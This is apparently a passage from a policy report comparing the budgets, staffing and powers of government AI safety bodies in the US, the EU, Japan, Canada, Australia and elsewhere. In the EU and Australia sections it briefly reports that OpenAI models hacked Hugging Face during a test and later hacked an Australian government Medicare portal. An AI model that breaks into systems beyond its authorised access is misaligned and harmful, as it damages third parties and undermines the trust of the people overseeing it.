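In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to the company. Chris Fall has since led the center. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, the part of its website describing the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

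Testing continued, according to two people familiar with the center's work cited by Transformer, but the results seem to have had little influence. When the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center had apparently tested the model only days earlier. Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among the president's advisers, several cabinet members and business leaders, in which the center had only a minor role. No law requires officials or companies to act on the center's findings.

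Critics see this as a threat to the center's independence. A testing body is useful to outsiders only if they can believe its reports, including when the results are inconvenient for the government or a company it favours. If the White House can dismiss a director partly because of where he used to work, and can keep test results from the public, the center becomes a source of private advice. People who could earn several times as much elsewhere may also be less willing to join. There is some evidence that the center has lost influence. The safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the UK institute and none found by the center. This is weak evidence about the quality of the center's work, because the companies choose what to list and the center may have reported its findings privately.

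The main argument for closer White House involvement is that it could bring the center more money. As a small office deep inside a standards agency, the center has few defenders when Congress divides up the budget, and from that position it got $10m a year for three years. The president's 2027 request would cut the rest of NIST heavily and increase funding only for the center, which NIST justifies by citing the president's AI plan. Kratsios has publicly backed more resources for the center. Transformer, which is critical of the administration's interventions, also says that the center lacks money, authority and influence. The center might gain all three if the president's advisers regarded it as their own.

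So far the evidence favours the critics, because the interventions have already happened, while the money has only been requested. Congress, which would have to provide the money, was already giving the center $10m a year before the White House showed any interest, and members of both parties on the House Science Committee supported the center. An institute can also be close to government and still publish its research, as the UK institute does. It is part of a ministry, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

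In its 2027 budget request, NIST promises eight published evaluation reports that fiscal year if Congress grants the increase and four if it doesn't. By 2029, the targets rise to twelve a year with the increase and five without it. The administration sent the request to Congress in the spring, then stopped the center's publications in June. Unless the administration lifts the ban, the center will miss even the lower target, however much money Congress provides.

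## The European Union: the AI Office's money and staff

The European Union's AI Office enforces the AI Act and has legal powers that neither the UK institute nor the US center has. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from AI companies, test their models and fine them. It also does work that the British and American bodies do not, such as writing guidance on the law and helping European companies develop and adopt AI, so its total budget would overstate what the EU spends on AI safety in the narrow sense. The closest match is the work of one unit, which checks how companies manage the most serious risks from general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

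The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and is not an independent agency. The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places it in the Commission's department for digital policy, whose annual plan it follows. The Commission takes the formal decisions on fines.

### A founding budget from existing programmes

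The Office started with €46.5m, according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, cited in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Transformer compares this with the UK institute's initial £100m, more than twice as much.

All of the €46.5m was probably redeployed from existing budgets. Under the founding decision, officials come from staff already in the department, the pay of other staff comes from the administrative budget of the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for spreading digital technology, and running costs come from the same programme's AI budget. The decision allows for extra officials through the annual budget but provides no new money itself. Kroet (2024) reported in *Commission’s staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* that member states questioned both the "reshuffled budget" and the plan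 to hire about 100 people.

Transformer doesn't give a period for the €46.5m. It is unlikely to be an annual budget, because it would pay the Office's current workforce for two to three years at the Commission's own staff costs. If it covers 2024 to 2027, when the EU's seven-year budget ends, it comes to about €12m a year, but that period is a guess.

Some of the redeployed money was still new to AI safety, since it would otherwise have subsidised the use of AI and now pays people to examine its risks. The shift is smaller than the headline sum, though, because the founding decision also tasks the Office with speeding up the use of trustworthy AI. Of the five units in the original plan, one supported research and another promoted uses such as weather modelling and cancer diagnosis, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils AI Office to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence*.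 The purpose of the money for those two units may have barely changed.

### What the Commission's documents show about yearly costs

The EU budget doesn't show the AI Office's yearly total, because the Office's money is spread over budget lines that also pay for other things. The most detailed figures concern the Office's expansion under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act. The Commission proposed the package in November 2025, and the European Parliament approved the final deal on 16 June 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The package makes the Office responsible for AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines.

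The proposal, which the Council of the EU has published, includes a financial statement. In it the Commission estimates that the new duties need 53 full-time posts and gives these costs, in millions of euros:

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for 48 contract staff and seconded national experts | 2.43 | 4.86 |
| Pay for 5 officials | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Other administrative costs | 0.24 | 1.45 |
| Operations | 0.50 | 0.50 |
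| Total | 4.11 | 7.75 |

The first column is lower because the Commission budgeted for the 48 posts for only six months of 2026. None of the money is new to the EU budget. The Commission planned to take it from Digital Europe's administrative budget for 2026 and mostly from the programme's AI budget for 2027. The operations money was already earmarked for the Office.

The Office planned to fill the 53 posts by moving 15 existing staff to the new duties and hiring 38 more. Pay for 38 contract staff comes to about €3.8m a year, roughly half of the €7.75m, and is the best estimate of what the expansion adds to the Office's resources before overheads. The Commission justified using Digital Europe money for these posts by saying that the changes would help to speed up AI development and deployment in Europe.

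Most of the new work falls outside the narrow definition of AI safety. It includes handling complaints, checking companies' paperwork, certifying some products before sale and, from 2028, running a supervised test environment, or sandbox, for new systems. It could also include some testing for dangerous capabilities, since the Commission mentions AI agents as a challenge, but the financial statement lists no separate sum for such testing.

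In the same document, the Commission budgets about €101,000 a year for each contract post and €188,000 for each official. At those rates, the existing Office's 145 staff cost between €15m and €27m a year, depending on the mix. The 38 people in its safety unit cost between €3.8m and €7.1m, which is this report's estimate of the Office's yearly spending on safety staff. The estimate is somewhat high because some of the unit's staff work on legal procedure and negotiations. The separate list includes the Office's regulation and compliance unit, the EU's research grants and the budgets of national bodies such as France's institute.

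### Planned and filled posts

The Commission took about two years to staff the AI Office at the level it had planned. In May 2024 it expected the Office to employ more than 140 people, Agence Europe reported. In July 2026 the Office had 145 staff in six units, including 38 in the safety unit and 34 in regulation and compliance, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). An undated page on the Commission's website gives a figure of more than 125, presumably from earlier in recruitment.

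*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the safety unit at 36 people, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian summary of a Politico report, puts it at 37. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology policy, gave a figure of more than 40 in an earlier reply to a member of the European Parliament. Staff joining and leaving could explain the difference. By any of these counts, about a quarter of the Office works on the safety of advanced models.

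It is less clear whether the 38 extra people have arrived. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the Office was already expanding by 38 people, but Soares had reported a day earlier that the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The later evidence supports Soares. Forkast reports a recruitment drive for about 40 contract staff with a deadline of 8 September 2026, and according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the positions are expected to open during 2027. The Commission had budgeted for the new staff from the middle of 2026, but the Office began enforcing the law without them.

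### Contracts and pay

Of the 48 non-official posts in the expansion, 43 are for contract agents and five are for experts on loan from national governments. The Commission hires contract agents on EU pay scales below those of permanent officials. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, attributes slow recruitment largely to the rigidity of EU pay scales.

The Commission's €101,000 for a contract post is about $120,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used in 2025. The US center's request for 2027 comes to about $200,000 in salary and benefits per filled post. The comparison is rough because the European average includes lawyers and administrators, and because EU staff pay an EU income tax instead of a national one, which makes their take-home pay more competitive than the gross figure suggests. A specialist with an offer from an AI company would still have to accept much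 lower pay to join the AI Office.

Jimmy Farrell, of the think tank Pour Demain, told Politico that the Commission needs a different administrative approach as well as more money, with secure contracts, competitive pay and direct lines of communication. The safety unit's history supports him. It had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, so Lucilla Sioli, who runs the whole Office, also managed the unit. During that time the unit prepared the code of practice, a set of voluntary commitments through which companies can show that they comply with the Act. In January 2026 the Commission appointed as head Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience of AI safety.

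The unit has hired some people from the industry. Simon Möller, who leads its work on AI safety, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined in early 2025 and has since left. Transformer found that at least two of the Office's staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. In a unit of fewer than 40, a few such departures can remove most of the expertise on one type of risk.

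### Buying expertise from outside

The Office has also paid outsiders to build its tests. In 2025 it opened a tender for contracts worth €9.08m in total. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes six contracts, five of them for particular risks. The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* lists the values of four of them.

| Lot | Value |
|---|---|
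| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.8m |
| Cyber attacks | €2.0m |
| Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8m |
| Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2m |
| Risks to society, and a sixth lot not tied to one risk | €2.28m together |

The last figure is the total minus the other four. All €9.08m counts as AI safety spending because the contractors' job is to help the Office assess risks from general-purpose models. At the Commission's rate for contract staff, this sum would pay all 38 people in the safety unit for more than two years.

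A group led by FAR.AI, a research non-profit, won the weapons lot. It will supply descriptions of how someone might misuse AI to make such weapons, benchmarks for those scenarios and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Other members include GovAI, SaferAI and SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats. SecureBio (2026) says it had already won a contract from the US center for similar evaluations, so the EU and US may be paying for overlapping work. That could be wasteful, but an organisation that has built one set of biological tests can probably produce the next more cheaply, and it is useful for two governments to have results they can compare.

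Contractors solve part of the hiring problem because they can pay market salaries. But only officials can choose which model to examine, judge whether a result shows a breach of the Act and defend that judgment against a company's lawyers. The contracts also create potential conflicts of interest. SaferAI has campaigned for the Office to use its powers early and often, and the Office now pays it to help build tests that may be used for enforcement.

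The AI Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Office to risks from general-purpose models. The Commission has appointed the panel, according to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape*. The Office provides the panel's administrative support under its founding decision, which sets aside no money for it. Paying the members for their time probably costs little compared with the €9.08m of contracts.

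### New duties from 2 August 2026

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to reduce a risk and have a model withdrawn from the EU market. A company that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to €15m or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

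The Office first used the new powers within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates its first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, so the earlier date is more likely. The Office sent some requests to developers of some of the most advanced models, covering security, outside testing and the monitoring of models already on sale. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

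A request for information takes little of a small office's money or staff time, because the company has to gather the evidence. Testing a model takes much more. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Office can run its own evaluation, which would require the contractors' benchmarks, computing time and people who can interpret the results. The best measure of its capacity is how many such evaluations it could run at once. So far it has mostly asked companies for information.

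The number of staff per company depends on which companies count as major. The six best-known signatories of the code of practice are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Politico reports that the unit will also supervise two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which brings the total to ten.

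| Staff | Number | Per major provider |
|---|---|---|
| Safety unit, July 2026 | 38 | 3.8 |
| Safety and compliance units, July 2026 | 72 | 7.2 |
| Both units with about 40 more staff | 112 | 11 |

Without the Chinese companies, the safety unit has just under five people per provider. These averages include managers and assistants, so fewer people could work on one company's models. The Commission has singled out four serious threats: weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks, loss of control and mass manipulation. Ten companies and four threats make 40 combinations, so the unit has about one person for each. Most of these companies also release several models a year.

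Some important cases may fall outside the AI Act however many people the Office has. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the Office's authority was uncertain when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face during a test, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### Calls for more staff

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argued in December 2024 that the safety and compliance units alone should have at least 200 people. They will have about 112, a little over half that number, if all the planned recruits arrive in 2027. Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

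Going from the present 72 staff to 200 would take 128 more people. Paying them would cost about €13m a year at the Commission's rate for contract staff, or €24m if all were officials. Either sum is tiny relative to the EU budget, so cost alone can't explain why the Commission has not asked for the money. Finding 128 qualified people would be harder than paying them. The Office took about two years to reach its original target of 140, even counting officials who were already in the department.

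The Commission has defended the quality of its staff more than their number. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after Anthropic revealed the capabilities of its Mythos model. Virkkunen replied that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and pointed to help from the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Anthropic had offered that agency access to Mythos. Virkkunen also said that companies would have to grant access to their models, where necessary, once the new powers took effect.

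That reply addresses skills better than workload. The Commission had already conceded in its financial statement that the Office's staff were fully occupied and could cover only 15 of the 53 posts the new duties required. The 38 proposed recruits would cover the rest, so they would not add capacity for the existing work on the most advanced models unless the Office assigned some of them to it.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI draws a different conclusion from the shortage. She told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement, so the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns in Dagens PS against devoting all its resources to cyber attacks and loss of control, because the Act covers a much wider range of risks. With 38 people, the Office can't fully satisfy both.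 If it followed Touzet's advice, more of its work would fall within the narrow definition of AI safety, with no change in its budget.

In October 2026, two months after enforcement began, Voss told a Politico podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. He had already complained about staff numbers, and now he also said that the Commission's working methods were unsuited to a technology that changes so quickly. Hiring in 2027 will do little to help with decisions the Office has to take before then.

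## Safety institutes in Asia, France, Canada and Australia

Six countries other than the UK and the US opened a safety institute, or gave an existing body that role, between February 2024 and November 2025. Slides by the Japan AI Safety Institute list Japan as the first, followed by Singapore, Canada, South Korea, France and Australia. India and China have instead linked existing universities and laboratories into networks. Most of these governments pay for the work through larger bodies, as the European Commission does with the AI Office, so their spending is harder to count than British or American spending. Canada has set aside an average of C$10m a year and Australia about A$7.5m. Japan gave its institute ¥8.8bn in a single supplementary budget. Singapore, South Korea, France, India and China have no figures as firm as these.

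### Three ways of paying for an institute

In November 2025 Australia announced a new budget line of A$29.9m for a safety institute it had yet to set up, then advertised jobs there. The institute will pay its own staff, so the announced sum is close to what it costs.

Japan's AI Safety Institute is a small secretariat that borrows staff from other organisations. It is inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a state agency for computer security and digital skills. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research bodies take part by sitting on committees, lending staff for fixed periods and sharing staff who hold two jobs at once, according to the institute's *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). The director, Akiko Murakami, has kept her job as a senior executive at the insurance group Sompo.

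The Indian government announced in January 2025 that its safety institute would consist of a central office under the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, and university research groups that take on projects. The professors stay on their universities' payrolls.

The choice affects the accounts. In a hypothetical example, three governments each list 30 people at their institute, and a full-time employee costs £100,000 a year. In the secretariat, 25 of the 30 are on loan and work there half-time. In the network, 28 are professors who work there one day a week.

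| | New budget line | Secretariat | University network |
|---|---|---|---|
| People listed | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| On the institute's payroll | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| Full-time equivalent | 30 | 17.5 | 7.6 |
| Staff cost in the institute's budget | £3.0m | £0.5m | £0.2m |
| Staff cost to the public | £3.0m | £1.75m | £0.76m |

The secretariat and the network appear to cost almost nothing because their own budgets include less than a third of the public spending on their work. The rest is in the budgets of ministries, laboratories and universities, under headings that don't mention AI safety. Headcount, by contrast, overstates the network's staffing. All three institutes can claim 30 people, but the network's working time is equivalent to fewer than eight full-time staff.

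Borrowing staff can still add to safety work if they are new to the field, but not if they already worked on safety and now publish under the institute's name. Governments also have a practical reason to borrow, since they can't match company salaries. Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, list joint appointments with universities, research sabbaticals from industry and rotating fellowships among the ways institutes have tried to attract people without competing on pay.

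### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute had about 30 staff in 2026, so the circulating figure of about 23 is too low for that year. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan of 7 April for strengthening the institute, counts 31 people, including some who share their time with IPA or with RIKEN, a national research laboratory. The institute's own *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), published a week earlier, gives about 30, full-time and part-time together. Because some staff are part-time, the full-time equivalent is below 30. It could be as low as the low teens, since neither document separates the institute's own staff from borrowed staff.

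Official headcounts for foreign institutes may also be unreliable. The institute's report puts the US center's staff at about 60, while the Cabinet Office's plan, using 2024 data, puts it at about 30. The report also gives the EU's AI Office about 60 staff, less than half the number a Commission official gave in July.

Most of the institute's known money has come from the supplementary budgets that Japan's parliament often passes after the regular one. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 (April 2024 to March 2025) provided ¥380m, or about ¥12m for each of the institute's 31 staff. If that had to cover everyone's salary and overheads, little would be left for contracts, so IPA's regular grant and the staff's home organisations were probably paying part of the cost.

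The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provided ¥8.8bn, 23 times as much. The Cabinet Office equates £100m with about ¥20bn, and at that rate ¥8.8bn is about £44m, two-thirds of the UK institute's £66m budget for 2025–26. It plans to use the money in four ways:

- methods for checking the safety of AI output, mainly in Japanese, which companies can then use;
- safety guidelines and checking tools for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own;
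- research by a national laboratory, AIST, on robots that work alongside people, leading to international standards;
- preparations for testing frontier models, agents and robots before release, including a dedicated test facility.

The plan doesn't divide the ¥8.8bn among the four. This report counts the whole sum as safety spending, as it does the budgets of the British and American bodies, but a strict reading of the narrow definition would exclude the robot research and some of the guidelines.

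Much of the institute's money will go to contractors. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), a project plan from the economy ministry, METI, traces one part of it. The Cabinet Office transfers the money to the ministry, the ministry passes it to IPA in an operating grant, and IPA pays companies to do the work. The same yen can therefore appear in several sets of accounts, and adding them up would count it more than once. By March 2027, the contractors must deliver one guide, one tool for assessing the risks of new AI systems, three datasets, one evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. The ministry's stated goal is to raise private investment in AI, with safety testing as a way to make companies confident enough to use it.

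It is less clear how much money the institute will have once the ¥8.8bn is spent. In its regular budget for fiscal 2025, the government assigned ¥600m to AI safety and security and about 300 times as much, ¥178bn, to AI innovation (Japan's Cabinet Office, *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和７年度予算）*). The request for fiscal 2026 included a new item, apparently ¥680m, for the institute and its partners to work on the security of AI agents (Japan's Cabinet Office, *令和８年度ＡＩ関連予算について*). Adding this to the ¥8.8bn might count the same work twice, because the item covers much the same subject as the ministry's project and the ministry says it is bringing the institute's expansion forward.

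Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, wants to end the government's reliance on supplementary budgets. The economy ministry will therefore move such spending into its regular request for fiscal 2027 of ¥7,727bn, about 2.5 times the previous year's, according to Jiji Press' *Economy Ministry to Seek 7.7 T. Yen in FY 2027 Budget*. This could give Japan's AI safety institute steadier funding, but Jiji's summary names robotics, semiconductors and critical minerals and doesn't mention the institute.

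#### Thirteen people on loan

In December 2025 Takaichi told ministers to aim for a 200-person institute, comparable in size to the British one, by drawing people from industry, universities and every ministry. A committee of her party had just proposed 60 as the immediate target, with every ministry sending at least one person. The Cabinet Office's plan sets targets of 60 people in fiscal 2026 and 100 by fiscal 2028, but gives no date for reaching 200.

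The institute needs 29 more people to reach 60. The government asked ministries to lend 13 people for one or two years, starting between April and July 2026. Five would write guidelines for fields such as health, finance and education, three would run the organisation, three would work on security, one would deal with foreign institutes and one would survey how people use AI. At most a few of these jobs involve testing models, so the institute would have to hire most of its extra technical staff itself, about 16 people if all 13 secondees arrive. The party committee also asked for permission to pay specialists more than civil servants earn, which suggests that it expected hiring to be difficult.

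Japan's Cabinet Office says the country's AI safety institute lacks the people and money to build evaluation tools or test models itself, and that it uses the national laboratories' work but does not direct them. For example, the National Institute of Informatics made datasets for improving the safety of Japanese-language models, and the safety institute supplied them to other countries under its own name. It also published as its own an automated tool for detecting harmful output that contractors including NEC had built. So far, the institute has produced guides for companies but has not checked any model for hidden backdoors or deliberate manipulation.

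The datasets would probably have existed without the institute, unlike the tool, which the institute paid for. Sharing the datasets with foreign governments may also have been useful, but it took a fraction of the effort of making them.

In its report, the institute calls itself a "virtual organization". It says that the many bodies involved have different rules for handling information, and that the layers of governance make it hard to respond quickly. The different rules matter particularly for testing, because companies that share unreleased models want to know exactly who will have access to them. Staff seconded for one or two years may also leave soon after they have learned the work.

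The April 2026 plan would change the institute's purpose from writing guidance to testing frontier models for misuse, including help with chemical and biological weapons. The institute had already signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025. By July its slides showed three groups, for strategy, evaluation research and safety verification, instead of the six teams it had described in March. The cabinet also revised its national AI plan in July to expand the institute's role and seek early access to new models, according to CoinGeek's *Japan bolsters AI defenses in wake of cyberattacks*, which draws on The Japan Times.

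### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea announced its plans around the Seoul summit of May 2024 and opened its institute that November inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state laboratory. Such a laboratory can provide offices, computing and researchers from its general budget, so even an official figure for the institute would probably understate its cost. The arrangement is somewhere between a separately funded institute and a secretariat, since Korean staff can work full-time on safety but still depend on a host that mainly develops technology.

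Japan's Cabinet Office classifies institutes by what they do, not by how governments fund them. It groups South Korea with Singapore and Canada as countries that rely on open-source tools and research communities to put safety methods into practice. It describes Britain and the US as building testing capacity inside government, and the EU and France as working through law. Japan says it wants the best of all three approaches.

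In May 2024, Singapore made an existing centre its AI safety institute: the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, founded in June 2022. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* reports that the Digital Trust Centre received a set-up grant of S$50m in 2022 and that the amount remaining is not publicly known.

The S$10m a year quoted for Singapore is S$50m spread over five years. The think tank gives no period for the grant, so the five years are an assumption. The figure is also a poor measure of spending on AI safety. The government awarded the money for digital trust in general, two years before the centre became a safety institute, and the centre's work includes ways to show where online content came from. Some of the S$50m had presumably been spent by May 2024. If the grant does run for five years, it ends in mid-2027, and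 a renewal would be the first sum Singapore had set with the institute's new role in mind.

Singapore's record also suggests that a repurposed body can work quickly. By 2024 it had tested a frontier model for weaknesses, while the EU's AI Office was still looking for someone to lead its safety unit. Singapore could move this early partly because it had worked on AI testing since 2019.

### India and China

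India's network has the lowest visible cost of the three models. The central office needs a few administrators and some money for projects, and universities supply the researchers, buildings and much of the computing. A project grant might pay for two doctoral students but not for the professor who supervises them. The same professor may hold grants from several ministries, so even a careful auditor would struggle to determine how much of the group's time is spent on safety.

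A network suits a country with strong computer science departments and no large testing body. It reaches many researchers cheaply, and they can work in languages that American and British testers neglect. Its weakness is access to unreleased models, because companies share these with a small number of people they can vet, and a dozen university departments do not fit that arrangement well. Kore and Dhawan warn that institutes in poorer countries risk becoming token members of international efforts if they lack money and technical capacity. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 but does not belong to the ten-member international network of safety institutes.

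China is also outside that network. Its counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions launched around the Paris summit of February 2025. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a state research academy for information technology. The association mainly represents them abroad, and they pay for safety research from their own budgets. A secretariat for the association would cost very little, and that cost would not measure Chinese spending on safety research.

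Even with full access to those budgets, China's spending on AI safety would be hard to separate from its spending on building models, because the Shanghai laboratory does both and its researchers may do both on the same project. The American and British institutes don't have this problem because they don't build frontier models. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, according to Japan's Cabinet Office. Money for that organization would count as spending on diplomacy unless it started testing models.

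### France

France's institute, INESIA, is even less of a separate organisation than Japan's. The government set it up in February 2025 by coordinating four existing bodies: the cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE and a state unit of data scientists who support regulators. INESIA is not a legal entity, so it has no payroll or accounts of its own, and the four bodies assign its staff.

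Some of INESIA's work predates the institute. In May 2024, Inria and LNE announced a joint programme to evaluate general-purpose AI, CSIS reports. The Centre for Future Generations lists the programme's tasks as developing new tests, providing the infrastructure to run them and organising regular evaluation campaigns, and gives its funding as "unclear". INESIA could therefore be active from its first day without any new spending, so outsiders can't tell from its activity how much the government added in 2025.

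A better estimate of the French institute's spending would come from the four bodies' own records of staff time, plus project grants. A guessed share of Inria's or LNE's budget would not be a useful estimate. One advantage of the French arrangement over Japan's is that two of the four bodies already specialise in testing, so the institute doesn't have to learn the work from the beginning.

### Canada

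The Canadian government allocated C$50m to its institute in the federal budget for 2024 to 2029, an average of C$10m a year. This figure is second-hand, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that calls the funding modest but stable. The think tank is not always precise about periods. Its table lists £100m for the UK institute as "secured until 2030", but its text describes the £100m as an initial investment with yearly funding on top. An error about the period is less likely for Canada because the total and the period both refer to a specific federal budget.

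The Canadian institute is unlikely to spend exactly C$10m, its five-year average, in any single year. It opened in November 2024, less than five months before the end of the Canadian financial year. If it spent C$2m in those months, it would have C$12m for each of the next four years.

Canada's institute belongs to the federal industry department and funds research through two organisations. The National Research Council, the government's laboratory organisation, works on problems that officials choose. CIFAR, a research charity in Toronto that has helped to run the national AI strategy since 2017, selects and funds projects by independent researchers, mostly at universities. Canada has a new budget line, as Australia does, and much of the work is done through universities, as in India. The funding can be identified because Parliament voted it for the institute, though other organisations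 employ the people it supports.

Canada funds research through CIFAR, so headcount is a poor measure of its activity. A few administrators can manage grants that support dozens of researchers, and comparing those administrators with the UK institute's 100 technical staff would make Canada look far less active than it is. Universities also pay the salaries of the professors who receive grants, so the total resources exceed C$10m a year, though some of those professors would have studied AI safety anyway.

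Two sums could be counted twice. The C$50m already includes grants from CIFAR's safety programme. The Canadian institute also joined the UK institute in launching the Alignment Project. If its contribution came from the C$50m, the money should appear under Canada or under the Alignment Project, but not both.

### Australia

Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, announced A$29.9m for a safety institute on 25 November 2025, with work to begin in early 2026, according to the blog hey.paris. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities*, a commentary from July 2026, gives the funding period as four years, which works out at about A$7.5m a year.

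If each employee costs A$250,000 with overheads, A$7.5m would pay for at most 30 people. Allowing for computing, travel and outside contracts, 15 to 20 is more realistic. The job advertisements covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, cyber attacks, loss of control, influence operations and broader risks from general-purpose AI. A staff of 15 to 20 would be about the size of one team at the UK institute, which covers roughly the same risks.

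IDM's commentary argues that the budget is too small for the range of work the government expects. It also sees the institute as part of a wider retreat, because the government had dropped a plan for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI after two and a half years of consultation. In February 2026, the government also scrapped an expert advisory body that it had spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up. Against that record, A$29.9m is a real commitment, but it is also a cheap substitute for regulation. The government presented it alongside a promise to rely on existing laws.

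The May 2026 column *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (QOSHE) proposes spending up to A$100m a year, 13 times the present average of A$7.5m, and points out that this is tiny beside a federal budget of A$735bn. The best argument against the increase is that Australia has no frontier developer. According to the blog hey.paris, an Australian tester may see models only after their release elsewhere, when testing does more to document problems than to prevent them. The blog suggests a narrower role, such as testing how imported models handle regional accents, Indigenous names and local rules. The present funding could plausibly pay for that.

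The institute may take on a larger role after an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website in June 2026. The site was a portal for Medicare statistics, and OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September. In November the government proposed a safety regulator (iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*), which could fine companies that fail to secure their models, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly or allow independent safety assessments. The institute would supply the technical expertise for assessing advanced models, according to Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. The government has not said when the fines will start or how large they will be, and Arab48's account mentions no extra money for the institute.

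### Growth, delay and new purposes by late 2026

Japan's institute has grown most in funding. Its growth in staff is less certain, because the count of 31 dates from April and the secondees were due by July. The government has also changed the institute's purpose from advising companies to testing models, but has not yet shown that the institute can do the testing.

In July 2026, about eight months after Australia announced its institute and well past the planned start, IDM described the appointment of the institute's general manager as recent. Before it has published much, the institute's purpose is changing from testing models for general information to advising a regulator that can issue fines. Canada planned flat funding for its institute, so inflation will reduce what the money buys each year unless a new budget adds to it. In 2024, Singapore turned a centre for digital trust into a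 safety institute.

Japan's institute lists meetings with South Korea and France in the year to March 2026, but that shows only that the South Korean and French institutes existed and sent people to meetings. India and China have expanded their diplomacy on AI, which is not evidence of more testing. The international network dropped "safety" from its name in February 2026 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All six institutes were still members in July.

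A dash in the table means that no work cited in this section gives the figure, not that the figure is zero. A national budget document may well give it.

| Country | Yearly sum | Staff | Year | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | ¥8.8bn, one-off; ¥380m in the previous supplementary budget | 31, including shared posts | Fiscal 2025 budget; staff in April 2026 | High for both; regular funding unclear |
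| South Korea | – | – | – | No figure to assess |
| Singapore | About S$10m, if the grant covers five years | – | Grant made in 2022 | Low: assumed period, and wider than AI safety |
| India | – | – | – | No figure to assess; most costs fall on universities |
| China | – | – | – | No figure to assess; members pay for their own work |
| France | – | Assigned by four existing bodies | – | Funding "unclear" in 2024 |
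| Canada | C$10m on average | – | 2024 to 2029 | Medium: second-hand, from a federal budget |
| Australia | About A$7.5m on average | – | Four years, announced November 2025 | Fairly high for the total; actual spending unknown |

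## Public grants for AI safety research

Governments also give grants for safety research to universities, charities and companies, which propose and run the projects themselves, whereas contractors deliver what an official has specified. The headline totals of the four main British programmes add up to almost £100m, and the main American programme had $20m. Both figures include money from companies or charities. The British figure also includes an £18m award that the funder cancelled and £4.5m for a second phase of grants that may never have opened.

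### The UK institute's first two funds

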